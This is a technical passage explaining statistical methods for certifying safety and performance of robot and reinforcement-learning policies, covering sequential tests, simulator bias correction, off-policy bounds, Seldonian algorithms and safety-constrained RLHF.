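A team that tests a policy under several conditions needs the same correction if it wants one statement that covers them all. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of noise in its observations and actions. They allowed a total error of 10%, so each bound had an error of at most 1.1%. This correction covers one policy and one type of noise at a time, so a buyer who picks the best of several suppliers' policies would have to divide the error further.

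Pass or fail decisions near the threshold can still vary by chance. The car policy failed with no added noise, where its bound was 5.10%, but passed at two levels of action noise, with bounds of 4.93% and 4.84%. The noise probably didn't make the policy safer, because the differences between the observed failure rates (4.60%, 4.44% and 4.35%) are small enough to come from sampling.

### Stopping a test early

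A team running expensive episodes will want to stop as soon as the result is clear, or continue if it is borderline. But an ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the number of episodes is fixed in advance. Suppose the team runs 59 episodes, sees one violation, and decides to continue to 93 episodes, the number at which one violation would have been acceptable. A policy that violates the limit in exactly 5% of episodes would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5% at most. Each further extension would add another chance to pass.

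Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. *Beyond Binary Success*, by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), introduces one called N-SCORE for showing that a new robot policy is better than an old one. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the new policy is no better:

1. Scale both policies' scores to lie between 0 and 1, and start with a stake of 1.
2. Choose a bet size $\xi$ between 0 and 1, using only earlier results.
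3. Run one trial of each policy and multiply the stake by $1 + \xi(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$, where $r$ is a policy's score.
4. Stop and conclude that the new policy is better if the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%. Otherwise return to step 2 until the trials run out.

If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, whatever bets the evaluator makes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can check it after every trial. With a bet size of 0.5, the stake passes 20 after eight consecutive trials in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, because $1.5^8$ is about 25.6.

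Snyder and colleagues applied their test to data from an earlier comparison of two robot policies, on five simulated tasks and five with physical robots. They also compared scoring only success or failure with giving partial credit for completed steps. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies:

| Setting | Fixed number of trials | Best sequential test, success only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
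|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

On a simulated vegetable-dumping task, N-SCORE needed 38 trials of each policy to separate the policies using partial credit. Using only success or failure, it couldn't separate them within 200 trials, while STEP, an earlier sequential test designed for success-or-failure scores, needed 154. But a result based on partial credit supports the claim that the new policy makes more progress on average, which doesn't always mean that it completes more tasks. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), one policy flipped a pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the whole task, which included serving it, in only four.

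The method also works for returns, as long as they have a known range. Separating PPO from another algorithm, DDPG, took 8 trials per policy on a simulated running robot and 267 on a balancing task where the returns varied more. On the balancing task, 1,000 trials couldn't separate two other algorithms, because both earned the highest possible return every time.

N-SCORE only compares two policies, but a team can adapt the idea to test whether one policy meets a cost limit. To show that fewer than 5% of episodes violate the limit, the team could multiply the stake by 1.04 after each clean episode and by 0.24 after each violation. If the true violation rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. The stake reaches 20 after 77 clean episodes, or after 114 episodes if one of them is a violation. The fixed tests need 59 and 93 episodes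 in the same cases. The adapted test needs more because it lets the team continue after a violation without invalidating the result.

### Dependent episodes and changed conditions

All of these methods assume independent episodes. This assumption often fails for factory robots, because they do one job after another without anyone resetting the scene. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a job might be moving one container from a pallet to a conveyor belt. If the robot leaves a container in an awkward position, the next few jobs become harder.

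Lee and colleagues therefore treat a whole run, rather than a job, as the unit of statistical analysis. The difference can be large. If every job in a run of $m$ jobs has the same correlation $\rho$ with every other, $n$ jobs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating an average. With ten runs of 100 jobs and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand jobs are worth about 92. In the extreme case where everything depends on how the robot was set up that morning, 59 clean jobs in one run are a single success, which gives an upper bound of 95% instead of 5%. Sequential tests need the same adjustment, so each run should contribute one result.

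Independent test episodes aren't enough if the test conditions differ from those in use. GS and colleagues' accepted policy for the point robot failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise. When they added noise to its observations, at a scale of 5% of each measurement's range, it failed in 39%. Both figures come from 10,000 episodes, so they are accurate for the conditions tested, but neither can be used to predict the other.

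Changes that affect a policy can be hard for people to notice. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight attempts from the same four positions. If the first 20 attempts had been independent draws from normal use, they would have given a 95% lower bound of 44% on the success rate, but only for the laboratory as it was then arranged. At a 44% success rate, eight failures in a row would have a probability of less than 1%.

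A team can reduce this problem by sampling test conditions from the range it expects in use, including different days, operators and equipment. It should also say which conditions the claim covers. If those conditions change, the team needs to run a new test.

### Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated trials could supply the large samples that these bounds require, but their bias may be unknown. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to measure the bias. Their method, SureSim, draws many environments at random and simulates the policy in all of them. It also runs the real robot in a random few, so that each real result has a simulated counterpart. The estimate is

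$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{all simulated trials}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from paired trials}}$$

where $f_i$ is the simulated score in environment $i$, $Y_i$ is the real score, $n$ is the number of real trials and $N$ is the number of extra simulations.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of several thousand simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 41 times in simulation and 35 times in reality. The correction is −6/50, or −12 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 68%. This estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is badly biased, because the paired trials measure the bias.

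The simulator still has to predict which real trials will succeed. If the two results disagree in only eight of the 50 pairs, the differences have a variance of about 0.146, compared with 0.21 for the real results. The 50 real trials then give about the same precision as 72 real trials without a simulator. But if the simulated and real results were unrelated, the variance of the differences would be about 0.36, and the correction would make the estimate less precise than the real trials alone. If the simulator were always too high by the same amount, the correction would be exact.

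Badithela and colleagues report that SureSim needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for two robot policies. As Abuelsamen notes, this reduction disappears when simulated and real results are nearly uncorrelated. A hedged version of SureSim also computes an interval from the real trials alone and splits the permitted error between the two intervals, which limits the loss from a poor simulator.

The confidence interval is valid for any sample size, however accurate the simulator is, provided that scores have a known range and the team draws the environments independently from the conditions of interest. If the team instead chooses the easiest environments for the real robot, the correction will be wrong for the others.

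### Bounds from a log alone

When a team can't run even one real episode, it can use high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, to compute a lower bound on a new policy's value from logged episodes. The method uses importance sampling, multiplying each logged episode's return by its importance weight. The weighted returns are independent, and each has an expected value equal to the new policy's value, so in principle the team can apply a bound such as Hoeffding's to them.

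The wider the range of the weighted returns, the more episodes a confidence bound requires, and this range can grow quickly with the number of decisions per episode. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the new policy is at most twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take any logged action. With one decision per episode, the largest possible weighted return is 2, and Hoeffding's bound requires 600 logged episodes for a margin of 0.1. With five decisions, the largest possible weighted return is 32, and the bound requires about 153,000 episodes. With ten decisions, it requires about 157 million.

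The 2015 method reduces the range by capping the largest weighted returns. If returns can't be negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Suppose one logged episode in a thousand has a weighted return of 800 and the rest have 0.2. The true average is about 1.0. With a cap of 5, the average falls to about 0.2, but the range shrinks from at least 800 to 5. The bound can be far below the policy's value if the cap is too low, because the average drops, or too high, because the range stays wide, so the team should choose the cap on separate episodes.

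This lower bound remains valid when the log lacks some of the new policy's actions, but it becomes more cautious. The returns those actions would have earned count as zero, which can only lower the average. A weighted importance sampling estimate, by contrast, can look excellent when a handful of healthy patients supply all the evidence.

To check a cost limit, the team needs an upper bound on the policy's cost. Capping costs would make the estimate too low, so the team can instead subtract the actual cost from the highest possible cost, treat the difference as a return, and compute a lower bound on it. Subtracting that lower bound from the highest possible cost gives the upper bound. With little relevant data, this upper bound is close to the highest possible cost, so the team can't show that the policy meets the limit.

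The guarantee still depends on the other assumptions of importance sampling, that the behaviour policy's action probabilities are accurate and that there are no unmeasured confounders. A website that randomises its recommendations can meet both by recording the probabilities it used, but a hospital usually can't.

### Algorithms that may return no policy

Seldonian algorithms build this kind of test into training. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), named them after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. If $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm produces from it, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, the algorithm must satisfy

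$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

For a cost limit, $g$ could be the policy's expected cost minus the limit. The probability refers to the random data, so the requirement applies to the algorithm and not to one particular policy. A common design works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
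3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate.
4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The second part plays the same role as a fresh test of one chosen policy. "No solution found" is an acceptable result because the team can keep using its current policy. Without that option, no algorithm could meet the requirement on a log too small to support any change.

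Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the policy decides how much insulin a person injects before a meal. They required that a new policy not increase the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar compared with the starting policy. A standard algorithm often broke this requirement, although its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. No failures in 200 independent trials give a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 1.5% on the algorithm's failure rate in that simulator. The requirement is relative, so a new policy may still be dangerous if the starting policy was.

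The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, but not the share of returned policies that are unacceptable. If a team applies an algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$ to 100 problems where every candidate violates the constraint, about five candidates may pass by chance, and every returned policy would be unacceptable. A team also loses the guarantee if it gets "no solution found" and keeps trying new candidates on the same test data without correcting for multiple tests.

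Some tasks involve several constraints, such as limits on collisions and energy use. The Seldonian framework sets a separate permitted probability of violating each constraint. If that probability is 5% for each of three constraints, the chance of violating at least one may be as high as 15%, so the team needs to set each at about 1.7% to keep the total at 5%. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for finding policies that, with high probability, perform at least as well as the existing policy on every objective. The method assumes that the team knows the policy that collected the data and that the numbers of states and actions are finite.

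Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Chittepu and colleagues train a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harmfulness. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below a limit. The margin is larger than an ordinary confidence interval because evaluating the same prompts repeatedly during training can lead to overconfidence that the model will stay below the limit.

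The final test computes an upper bound on the average cost of the model's responses to held-out prompts. Each response counts as a single decision, and the new model can generate its own responses, so the test doesn't need importance weights. Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

"Safe" in this guarantee means a low average score from the learned cost model on prompts like those in the test set. The bound doesn't cover harms that this model fails to detect, or prompts meant to provoke harmful responses if the test set contains none. The statistical test uses Student's t-distribution, so rare responses with very high costs can make the bound too low, although Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

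The limit is also hard to interpret. Pairwise judgements determine only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every score would fit the judgements equally well, but far fewer language models would pass the test. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, added terms to the cost model's training that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so a team would need separately labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses to know what a given limit permits.
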